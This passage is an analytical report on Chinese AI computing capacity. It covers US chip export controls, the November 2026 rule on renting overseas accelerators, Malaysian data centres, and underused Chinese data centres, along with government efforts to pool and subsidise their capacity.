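Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast in total and can hold a larger model in memory, but it needs more than five times as many accelerators and uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. China can supply the electricity, but memory is a bigger problem because the system uses about twice as much HBM for each unit of speed, and Chinese manufacturers can't yet produce HBM in volume.

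Software also gives Nvidia an advantage. Most developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so moving a large training run to Ascend chips takes a lot of work. According to Tom's Hardware, officials steered DeepSeek towards Huawei chips for training, but it later went back to Nvidia. Training on Ascend chips is possible, however. In 2025 Huawei's researchers described how they trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 of them at 30% of theoretical speed. Other developers would probably find this harder, because Huawei's engineers know the hardware better than any customer does. A company choosing a training cluster should test its own code on Ascend chips before relying on their advertised speed.

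### Do the controls slow Chinese AI or speed up substitution?

Supporters of strict controls want to preserve America's lead and keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress in January that H200 sales would "supercharge" Beijing's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely.

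Mast's committee then voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to restrict chip exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). It would give Congress 30 days to block individual export licences. In July a Senate committee included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, Forkast reports.

The licensing figures support the view that export controls limit China's computing capacity. Exporters asked to ship 3.4 million chips in six months. If most were H200s, they would have more than doubled China's official total of 2.2 million H100 equivalents. Some requests were probably duplicates or speculative, but even half the chips would have raised the total by about three-quarters. Smuggling only partly offsets the controls, because the number of smuggled chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, is small compared with American purchases.

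Opponents of strict controls argue that selling American chips to China keeps Chinese developers using American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, their orders pay for Huawei's next chips, and their engineers improve Huawei's software.

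Some evidence from late 2026 supports this view. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets, which include rented computing services, to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Weigh Shifting Part of 2027 Nvidia-Related Spending* (2026) reports that Tencent may move as much as half. The companies made the change after the American government restricted their access to chips abroad.

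Huawei and its Chinese rivals already have more orders than they can fill, so in the short run more money for them mainly raises prices. Selling H200s to China would not have taken much business from Huawei in 2026, because Huawei could have sold its whole output anyway. The argument for selling is stronger over five or ten years, because H200 sales could deprive Chinese chipmakers of the steady orders that make it easier to finance factories and give engineers a reason to fix the software.

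The January rule was also a test of whether easing the controls would slow China's switch to domestic chips. American officials approved the export of hundreds of thousands of chips, but Beijing kept most of them out. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence, according to Particle News' *Congress demands H200 export rationale*. Easing the controls therefore did not restore demand for American chips as its supporters had hoped. They can reply that Beijing had already learned from three years of restrictions not to depend on Nvidia, which remains possible on the evidence.

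The controls on finished chips have probably reduced China's training capacity so far, but they have also made China more determined to replace American suppliers. How fast it can replace them depends more on chipmaking equipment and memory, which American controls also cover. Chinese chip executives put their country five to ten years behind the leaders in AI data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The MATCH Act, which is in the same Senate defence bill, would tighten the equipment controls. If a Chinese company began making good HBM in volume and SMIC expanded its most advanced production, blocking Nvidia's sales would have much less effect on China's training capacity.

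## Renting computing capacity abroad after the American rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import an accelerator may still be able to use one in another country over a network. For years, this remote access let Chinese developers legally use chips that American officials would not allow into China. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying such chips to a data centre has needed an American licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more than a fairly small amount of computing capacity.

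### Why Chinese companies went abroad

American export law long controlled where a chip went and who owned it, but not who used it remotely. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

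Supplying an advanced chip to a company headquartered in China required a licence anywhere outside the United States, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Alibaba therefore needed a licence to own H100s in Singapore, but it could rent them from a Singaporean or Malaysian owner without one.

Renting abroad also gave Chinese companies access to better chips. On the cost estimates used earlier, Nvidia's GB200, which is barred from export to China, costs about a third less than Huawei's CloudMatrix system for the same amount of computation.

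Malaysia became the main host in South-East Asia. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the government has approved 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Only 55 were operating in November.

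### How much capacity, and which models

The best available estimate is still Zakaria's rough figure of just over a million H100 equivalents, which is more than a third of the AI capacity that Chinese companies could use in spring 2026.

The figure is at least physically plausible. A million H100s would need about 1,600 megawatts including cooling, or 7% of the maximum demand of Malaysia's approved projects. A single intermediary may account for a large part of the total. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents capacity to Chinese customers. At an assumed $40,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 accelerators. Some of those chips may have ended up in China, in which case they should be counted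 as smuggled chips instead.

Evidence about where particular models were trained comes mostly from unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba (main model family Qwen) and ByteDance (main model family Doubao) were training their latest large language models in South-East Asian data centres. DeepSeek was an exception because it trained its models in China, having bought many Nvidia chips before the export bans.

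Smaller developers went abroad too. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server.

### What the rule requires

BIS announced the rule in mid-November, and it took effect when it was published on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies while officials collect comments, and they may still revise it. The table is based on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

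| Provision | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres serving Chinese companies | A licence for advanced chips used in a centre that gives these companies more than 12,000,000 TPP | From 19 November 2026 |
| Services already above that level | A licence to continue | Within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027 |
| Chips for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | A licence even if no customer is Chinese, except for qualifying American companies | From 19 November 2026 |
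| Public comments | | Until 19 January 2027 |

The first requirement applies worldwide. It covers customers whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed places include mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran.

The rule restricts the rental service by controlling the chips. Anyone who exports a chip, re-exports it to another country or transfers it within a country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will go into such a data centre. An operator that bought chips for Malaysian banks and later wants to rent them to Alibaba above the threshold also needs a licence, because the rule treats this change of use as a transfer. These requirements still apply if the chips are put into a foreign-made server.

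American cloud companies can send chips to their own sites in the five listed countries without a licence if the exporter reports the transactions. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not appear to cover the separate licence requirement for data centres with Chinese customers. If it does not, Amazon can expand in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor but cannot freely rent the new chips to ByteDance.

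The new requirement does not seem to cover data centres inside the United States, since BIS describes it as aimed at third countries and an export by definition leaves American territory. Chinese companies might look for capacity there, although American authorities could inspect those sites and demand their records more easily than abroad.

### How much training fits below the threshold

At 15,824 TPP per H100, the threshold corresponds to:

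12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

These would need about 1.2 megawatts, including cooling. With newer hardware, the threshold is about 330 B200s, or just over four of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems. The 2,400 chips in the Wall Street Journal's account would be about three times the threshold if they were H100s.

At the 40% efficiency assumed for earlier examples, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second. The next table shows how long two well-known training runs would take at that speed. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, is based on the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported using on H800s, which calculate at the same speed as H100s.

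| Training run | Size | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million chip-hours | 5 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 operations | 2 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 operations | 53 years |

Using mostly 8-bit numbers could at best halve the training times for GPT-4 and Grok 4. Even then, no developer could realistically train a model the size of Grok 4 below the threshold. But a company could still train a useful smaller model like DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best openly available models at the end of 2024, or adapt a larger one to a particular industry.

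The limit seems to apply to all the Chinese customers of a data centre together. Ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would then exceed it, even though none could train a large model. Officials could avoid this by counting each customer separately, but then one developer might divide its order among several front companies.

A developer might instead rent 750 H100s at each of twenty sites. To address this, the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This covers the most important case for training, in which chips at different sites work on one model. It is less clear whether sites owned by different operators would count as linked if only the customer connected them.

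Inference needs no such link between sites, but little of the existing business would fit below the threshold. Keeping each site below it would mean spreading a million H100 equivalents across more than 1,300 unlinked sites. If all 55 operating Malaysian data centres served Chinese customers up to the threshold, they could offer about 42,000 H100s in total.

### Who has to know what about a customer

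In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company ignores warning signs. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by not asking questions. According to Johnson, the rule directs data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to check their customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries.

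The events around Megaspeed suggest how hard the rule will be to enforce. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a building owned by the Malaysian group YTL. In such an arrangement, the building's owner may know only its tenant, and the chip supplier only the company that places the order. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" Chinese companies, which should include services that pass through an intermediary, but someone still has to trace each service to its final user.

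On 24 November the American government put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Liang (2026) reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Apex's registered address is a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease. An operator who checked only the country of registration would have treated Apex as an ordinary Singaporean customer.

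Governments can disagree about which country such a company belongs to. The American list placed three of the seven companies in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, was not a Malaysian entity and was not a data-centre operator or tenant in the country. Tan identifies it as an Indonesian subsidiary.

Alibaba told reporters that the listing was "erroneous" and that it would use every legal avenue against it. It also says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). That denial and the report about Johor could both be true, because diversion means sending chips to a forbidden place or user, and renting chips that stayed in Malaysia was generally legal before 19 November.

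The purpose of a rental is harder to check than the customer's identity. The rule exempts recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos shown to users of online shops and social media. This exemption covers a large part of ByteDance's and Alibaba's foreign business. But accelerators that rank videos can also train a language model, and the operator of a data centre often cannot see which program its customer is running. Long periods of steady, heavy use across many connected chips would be a useful warning sign, though training a large recommendation model could produce the same pattern.

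Enforcement has been slow so far. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025 (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The blacklisting came 17 months after the inspection, and a developer could complete several training runs in that time. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

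According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule, which BIS has to enforce. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, who had never seen this happen with a BIS rule before.

### How far the government's authority reaches

A challenger to the rule could argue that the government has rewritten the law without Congress. BIS said for years that cloud computing was outside its regulations, and data-centre operators signed contracts on that basis. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to extend the controls to remote access, saying the existing ones did not cover it. The House has passed it, but it has not become law.

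The government would answer that the rule still regulates chips. BIS already restricts exports according to how the buyer will use them, and using a chip to serve a forbidden customer is one such use. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule "materially narrows" the earlier opinions but does not entirely overturn them. The government's case therefore looks fairly strong for chips that suppliers ship from now on.

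The government's legal case is weaker for chips that were already abroad. A data centre that has served Alibaba since 2025 and makes no changes is not exporting anything, and may not be transferring anything. The rule still requires it to get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legal status of such earlier projects "contestable".

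The threat may work even if no court ever decides the question. Data centres need spare parts, software updates and, every few years, new chips, so few operators would give up American supplies to keep one Chinese customer. An operator that plans to run its present chips until they fail has less to lose.

The fewer licences officials grant, the closer the rule comes to a ban. If they approve most applications for ordinary commercial work, the rule will mainly give the American government a list of who uses large clusters abroad. That list would be valuable for compute governance, since nobody currently has more than a rough estimate of this use.

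### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has accepted much of the American policy while trying to keep Chinese investment. On 12 November, before the rule appeared, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Six days later he told operators to comply with the new restrictions. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they affect services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). After the blacklisting, Malaysia's investment authority advised operators not to host or provide services to the seven companies.

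Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 1 December that the country would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would reject similar restrictions on Chinese and other investors (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). His remarks mostly concerned chip factories, whereas the November rule concerns who uses chips in data centres, so they do not show how strictly Malaysia will police Chinese tenants.

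Malaysia has reasons to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. American companies were its largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, investing about 60 billion ringgit, and Chinese companies invested about 38 billion. The US Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it could respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements.

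The rule has already made lenders and investors more cautious. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that projects which depend heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the capacity companies had signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen".

The former manager's estimate probably overstates the loss of real data centres. He also explained that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity before they had customers, to lock in the price, and expected Chinese clients to take half of it. They would have cancelled some of those projects anyway. Data centres that serve American companies, or that host social media and online shops, should be less affected.

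### Will the work move to China?

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned on 19 November that the company might build less data-centre capacity than planned, but also promised more investment in Chinese chips and their suppliers, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. In Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), Wu says that domestic computing is developing faster than Alibaba expected and will become the main source of its cloud division's growth.

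Demand for computing capacity can move to China faster than Chinese supply can grow. Replacing a million H100 equivalents would take about 1.3 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Huawei would need more than a year and a half to supply them at the rate it shipped AI chips in 2025, and other customers are already waiting. Electricity would be a smaller problem. Running the chips in Huawei's systems would use about 24 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly a seventh of what Chinese data centres used in 2025.

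Beijing could make up some of the loss sooner by admitting the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If there really are 600,000 of them, they would replace about 60% of the rented capacity. Officials would have to choose between helping developers now and protecting orders for Chinese chipmakers.

Strict enforcement would probably reduce the capacity that Chinese companies can use for training over the next year or two. It would hurt Alibaba and ByteDance more than a developer that already trains its models in China. In the longer term, it would add to the pressure on both companies to switch to Chinese chips.

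Chinese companies could also rent in countries where the authorities make fewer checks. The rule also covers chips in those countries, but American officials would find it harder to learn who used them. The rule may also become part of a wider bargain, since BIS announced it as Trump was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely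 exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The practical effect depends on which models and cluster technologies the final list names.

The distinction between deployment and access could shape where Chinese companies put their data centres. Alibaba would probably need Chinese permission to copy a restricted model to its own servers in Malaysia, but would not need it to run the same model in Hangzhou and let Malaysian customers use it over the internet. A company that trained a model abroad might also need permission to first send restricted software or an earlier version of the model out of China. The inclusion of clusters could affect Huawei if it wanted to use its own methods of connecting chips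 to build a large system for a foreign customer.

Washington now restricts remote access to chips because a Chinese company can train a model on a chip it never possesses. But Beijing's draft lets foreign customers use Chinese models remotely, because they can do so without obtaining a copy. A Chinese company that wanted to avoid both sets of controls would train and run its models on Chinese chips at home and sell access to the models abroad. That would put more of its computing capacity under Beijing's authority and add to the shortage of Chinese chips.

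## Preventing idle capacity: project approval, vouchers and shared networks

In 2025 customers used little more than a third of the accelerator-hours that Chinese AI centres offered, by one official estimate, yet Tencent and Alibaba say they can't get enough capacity. Chinese companies that lose rented chips abroad could in principle use the idle accelerators at home, but many of these are too slow, too scattered or too hard to program for their purposes. Since 2025 the government has tried to stop cities from building more underused centres and to find customers for the existing ones.

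### Rates of use since 2024

In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Centre, a research body under the NDRC, warned that many places were building data centres to suit suppliers' sales plans instead of market demand (Pan, *Tech war*). A year later Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused (AIwire, *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall*, 2025). In July 2025 four sources told Reuters that around 20 to 30% of capacity was in use (Malay Mail, 2025). Reuters also counted over 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

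The earlier example of a western centre with fewer than half its racks filled dates from the same period. ChinaTalk reports that the centre had about 1,000 accelerators and was more than 20 kilometres outside its city. Chinese articles were still citing it in July 2026, so several accounts of idle capacity rely partly on one old case.

By 2026 the largest companies were complaining of shortages. Tang Daosheng told Wang and Yang that Tencent had never had quite enough computing infrastructure. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that almost no card in its cloud servers was idle, according to 虎嗅's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). One leading model developer stopped accepting new subscribers because it was close to the limit of its capacity, as Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) recounts. Estimates of average use stayed low:

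| Period | Rate | What it measures | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 20–30% | Not defined | Four Reuters sources |
| 2025 | 36.8% | Accelerator-hours used, out of those supplied | CAICT |
| June 2026 | Under 30% | Speed reached, multiplied by how fully chips are loaded | Tencent Cloud |
| June 2026 | Under 60% | Not defined | The start-up Infinigence |
| End of June 2026 | 71.4% | Racks filled, in all computing facilities | MIIT |

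### Racks filled, hours rented and chips at work

These rates can all be correct because they measure different things. MIIT's 71.4%, reported in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026), covers ordinary data centres as well as AI centres and counts a full rack as used even if its chips are idle. It is above the government's 60% target for the end of 2025.

CAICT's figure compares 1.4 billion accelerator-hours used with 3.8 billion supplied. That supply is less than it sounds:

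3.8 billion hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 434,000 accelerators

China's official computing capacity in mid-2025 was equal to about 800,000 H100s. Most of the country's chips are slower than an H100, so it probably had over a million accelerators, and CAICT seems to have left out more than half of them. If CAICT left out clusters that cloud companies run for their own use, its low utilisation rate mainly applies to centres that rent to others, and Alibaba could be right that its own chips are busy.

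Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud multiplied two factors, according to 虎嗅's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). On average, chips reach 0.6 of their potential speed and carry half of a full load:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

虎嗅 is too pessimistic in concluding that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing capacity are wasted, because no chip reaches its full theoretical speed on real work. Even if customers kept every chip fully loaded, Zhang's measure would rise only to 60%. More customers would keep the chips busier, but getting more speed from a fully loaded chip depends on better programs and faster connections.

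### What an unused hour costs

The 100-megawatt Huawei site from the cost example would hold about 68,700 accelerators. Its chips, building and staff cost 1.9 billion yuan a year, whether or not anyone uses them:

1.9 billion yuan ÷ (68,700 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 3.16 yuan per accelerator-hour

Revenue from the hours that customers use has to cover the cost of the idle hours. The table excludes electricity used by idle chips, so it slightly understates the cost when use is low.

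| Cost per accelerator-hour used (yuan) | 30% use | 80% use |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, building and staff | 10.53 | 3.95 |
| Electricity at 0.43 yuan per kWh | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 11.28 | 4.70 |

Huxiu (虎嗅) puts the break-even point for small operators in western China at about 70% of capacity. At the same price, an operator using 30% of its capacity would recover only 43% of its fixed costs.

Once the operator has bought the chips, though, renting them out at any price above 0.75 yuan an hour loses less money than leaving them idle. This helps explain the price war that *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026) describes among centres with fewer than 500 accelerators. Cheap offers from such centres are a sign of spare chips and a poor guide to what new capacity would cost.

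### How shortage and surplus coexist

According to 郭, centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are running at nearly full load and have sold their planned expansions in advance, while most centres with lesser-known brands are idle. Some high-end cards are still worth 70% of their original price after five years. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan that Chinese chips worked only with certain models, so companies needed Nvidia cards to train or use foreign models.

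Size matters too, but less neatly than one might expect.

| Accelerators in the centre | Use, according to 郭 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 25–40%, with over 70% of racks filled |
| About 1,000, leading projects | 60–85% |
| About 1,000, most state-owned or western projects | 25–45% |
| Fewer than 500 | No rate given; most lose money |

The largest clusters are no busier than the weak middle group. 郭 says they take six to eight years to repay their cost and may well lose money in the first two or three, so their use may be low because some are new. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Alibaba's account. Either Alibaba is far better than average at filling its clusters, or 郭's rate for large clusters includes chips working below full speed.

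Poor operation wastes capacity even when the chips are suitable. Economic Daily describes a centre whose staff did not understand the chips' basic software. Utilisation stayed low until the manufacturer's engineers came to work on site and raised it above 80%. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) argues that 1,000 accelerators with slow connections and crude scheduling can do less than 200 well-tuned ones.

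Developers also planned many of these centres for data storage or training, but customers now want inference, often with a quick response. According to MIIT figures in IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026), western China has 32.6% of intelligent computing capacity and the east has 55.9%. These figures show how far computing has moved west better than provincial rankings do, although "western" here includes Chengdu and Chongqing. 郭 cites market estimates that the west generates only 11% of demand and the east 74%. If total demand equalled supply, about 470 EFLOPS of western capacity would have to serve other regions or stand idle.

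Network delay explains only part of this mismatch. 郭 reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, while Wang and Yang report that every province is now within 20 milliseconds of the hubs. Slow local networks at either end could account for the difference. Even a 100-millisecond delay would mainly rule out tasks that need a near-instant response, such as controlling a self-driving car.

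郭's estimate that high-end capacity falls about 17% short of demand appears to be mistaken. It compares June's 2,185 EFLOPS with a figure of 2,576.5 from the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur. In 赵's *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布* (2026), the second figure is a forecast of China's capacity in 2026, so the gap measures expected growth. The companies' complaints are better evidence of a shortage.

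### Why local governments overbuild

According to 虎嗅, local officials' targets are based on the money invested, the number of racks and the PFLOPS installed. A city can therefore meet its targets on the day a data centre opens, even if the centre never attracts a customer. The operator, however, earns money only from the computing hours it sells.

Cities also copy one another. 虎嗅 cites a finding by the urban research institute of the news outlet Yicai that 119 cities mention AI in their current five-year plans. It also reports 458 tenders connected with AI computing centres in 2024. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre. The Strategist reports that Xi Jinping has asked whether every province needs to develop AI, computing capacity and new energy vehicles. He also criticised officials who invest hastily and leave before the debts come due.

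Public-sector support makes weak projects look safer. Local governments have offered subsidies, lower rents and tax benefits, and builders expected governments and state-owned firms to become customers, a project manager told Reuters. State-owned companies can often borrow cheaply because banks assume the local government will help if a project fails.

If Dong'e had borrowed the full 1.5 billion yuan for ten years at an assumed rate of 3%, it would owe about 176 million yuan a year. If the chips lasted five years, the county would still be paying for them for another five years after scrapping them, or would have to borrow again to replace them.

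There seem to be no public figures for how much local government debt comes from AI data centres. Reuters found 24.7 billion yuan of state purchases for computing centres in 2024, ten times the 2023 total. Even if the real sum was several times larger, it would be small next to the tens of trillions of yuan that Chinese local governments owe in total. The risk is greater for a single county, or for an already heavily indebted province like Guizhou. The Strategist says Guizhou has not made a profit on its data-centre expansion.

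### Reviewing projects before construction

The NDRC began a nationwide assessment in early 2025 and scrutinised projects planned after 20 March more closely. According to a person who spoke to Reuters, it wants to see a customer's contract to buy computing capacity and sets a minimum rate of use. It has not published the minimum.

Both requirements address the right problem, because they make a local government find customers before it spends the money. But a city could manipulate them by having one of its own companies sign the purchase contract, or by installing old servers to meet a minimum based on filled racks. A better test would require payment from an independent customer for a stated number of accelerator-hours. The minimum must also be high enough. With a break-even point of 70%, a minimum of 50% would let through many projects that lose money.

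The review's effect is hard to see so far. The 18 months of cancellations that Reuters counted began more than a year before the review, so many of them must have had other causes. China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation at the end of 2024 and more than 500 by June 2026, although the two counts may use different definitions. About 400 more were planned or under construction at both dates, though the later figure may have been copied from the earlier report. These counts show no sign that construction has slowed.

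The NDRC also has conflicting aims. At a meeting on 30 July 2026, it told officials to build computing facilities in an orderly way, but also to stop investment from falling and to push ahead with the six infrastructure networks, according to 金融界's *国家发改委* (2026). An official under pressure to raise investment has little reason to reject a large data centre.

### Vouchers and smaller purchases

A computing voucher pays part of a customer's bill, so public money subsidises the use of computing capacity instead of its construction. Cities have issued vouchers since 2023. Hohhot has set aside 50 million yuan a year for them as part of a 128 million yuan fund for computing and AI, according to 廉 (2026).

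At the 4.70 yuan an hour calculated above, 50 million yuan would buy about 10.6 million accelerator-hours, enough to run 1,200 of Huawei's chips for a year. Those chips would provide about 0.9 EFLOPS, or less than 1% of the roughly 120 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity that Hohhot reports. Assuming each voucher covers 30% of a bill, the programme could support at most about 2.6% of the city's capacity. Hohhot aims to more than triple its total capacity in 2026, which would reduce that share.

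Vouchers are therefore far too small to fill large centres, but they can help individual users. Xie Chunhua, who runs a one-person software business in Yichang, says they greatly reduced his costs, according to 贵阳日报 (2026). Nobody appears to have measured how much of the subsidised work customers would have paid for without the vouchers. The Strategist reports that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better vouchers than poorer western cities such as Kunming, which may draw customers away from the places with the most spare capacity.

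Selling computing in smaller amounts may do more to prevent idle capacity. DataCanvas charges 18 yuan for a unit equal to 312 trillion operations per second for one hour. Its chairman, Fang Lei, told Wang and Yang that some small companies with occasional traffic spend about 2 million yuan a year this way, whereas a conventional lease would have started at tens of millions. At 18 yuan a unit, an hour of the Huawei chip in the example would cost 45 yuan, almost ten times its cost at 80% use. But a customer that needs the chip for two hours a day still saves money, and DataCanvas can sell the other hours to someone else.

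### MIIT's nodes and the national computing network

*China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (Gong, 2025) reported that MIIT released its interconnection plan on 30 May 2025. The plan covers "public" computing capacity, meaning capacity that an operator offers to outside customers. MIIT wants common standards and links between the leading providers by the end of 2026, and most public capacity nationwide connected by 2028.

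Under the plan, each pool of chips receives a code that records its owner, location, type and specifications. A customer searches a platform for a suitable pool and checks whether it is available. Shared software interfaces let the customer send data and start the job, and the platform measures how much computing the job uses. MIIT calls the system "1+M+N", for one national node, several regional nodes and several industry nodes. China Southern Power Grid, China Telecom and the State Power Investment Corporation plan to finish the power industry's node by June 2027, according to 第一财经's *国家队组团推动“算力跟着绿电走”* (2026).

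郭 reports that by October 2026 MIIT's system had connected 578 pools in all 31 mainland provinces. That is few compared with the 7,000 or more computing centres MIIT had licensed by mid-2025, though one pool can span several centres.

The National Data Administration's separate platform for the national computing network receives data from about 70% of the country's intelligent computing capacity, but at the end of 2025 it could schedule jobs on only about 7%. For most centres, officials can therefore see that chips are idle but cannot assign work to them.

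The best reported result comes from Zhengzhou, where the server maker Sugon runs the core node of a national supercomputing network with tens of thousands of Chinese accelerators. A vice-president of its local subsidiary told Xinhua that moving jobs between centres and smoothing out peaks had raised use across that network from under 50% to full load, according to 贵阳日报. This claim comes from the operator, without supporting data. Demand for AI rose very quickly over the same period and would have filled some of the chips anyway.

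Falling network prices are more tangible evidence. Fang says a 100-gigabit-per-second line between Jinan and Beijing cost over a million yuan a year two years ago and now costs 200,000–300,000 yuan. The current price is about the cost of owning and running seven of the Huawei accelerators for a year.

### What makes pooling difficult

Software is the largest obstacle, because moving a program to another maker's chips takes a lot of work. Infinigence's chief executive, Xia Lixue, told Wang and Yang that Chinese centres use more than ten kinds of AI chip with different software. Tom's Hardware expects that a national platform would have to let customers choose their hardware, which would help fill unused Nvidia clusters but leave other chips idle. Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, is more optimistic and told a conference in 2025 that users would not need to know which chips they were using.

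Tang points to the distance between chips and data. If idle accelerators are in the north and a company's data is in the south, moving the data can cancel out much of the benefit of using them. Companies also have to trust an unfamiliar operator with customer records or an unreleased model. In its plan, MIIT tells operators to clarify who is responsible for security, but a bank may still prefer to pay more for its own servers.

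Prices are hard to compare because an hour on one accelerator can be worth several hours on another. A unit like DataCanvas's helps, but it measures theoretical speed, so a customer could pay the same for a chip that runs its program badly. Economic Daily says operators also lack a trusted way to measure and settle payments when a job moves from one owner's machines to another's.

Most of the capacity that companies offer to the pool is likely to be what other customers have already turned down, because Alibaba and Tencent can use nearly all their good chips themselves. Better scheduling can connect users to suitable chips elsewhere, but it does little to make use of chips that nobody can program.

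### Training one model at several sites

Some people in the industry hope to make up for the shortage of large clusters by connecting smaller ones. Fang argues that Chinese companies, held back by weaker chips, can support large training runs by linking scattered sites. MIIT's plan is more ambitious, with the goal of training models with up to 10 trillion parameters on clusters of 100,000 accelerators from different manufacturers.

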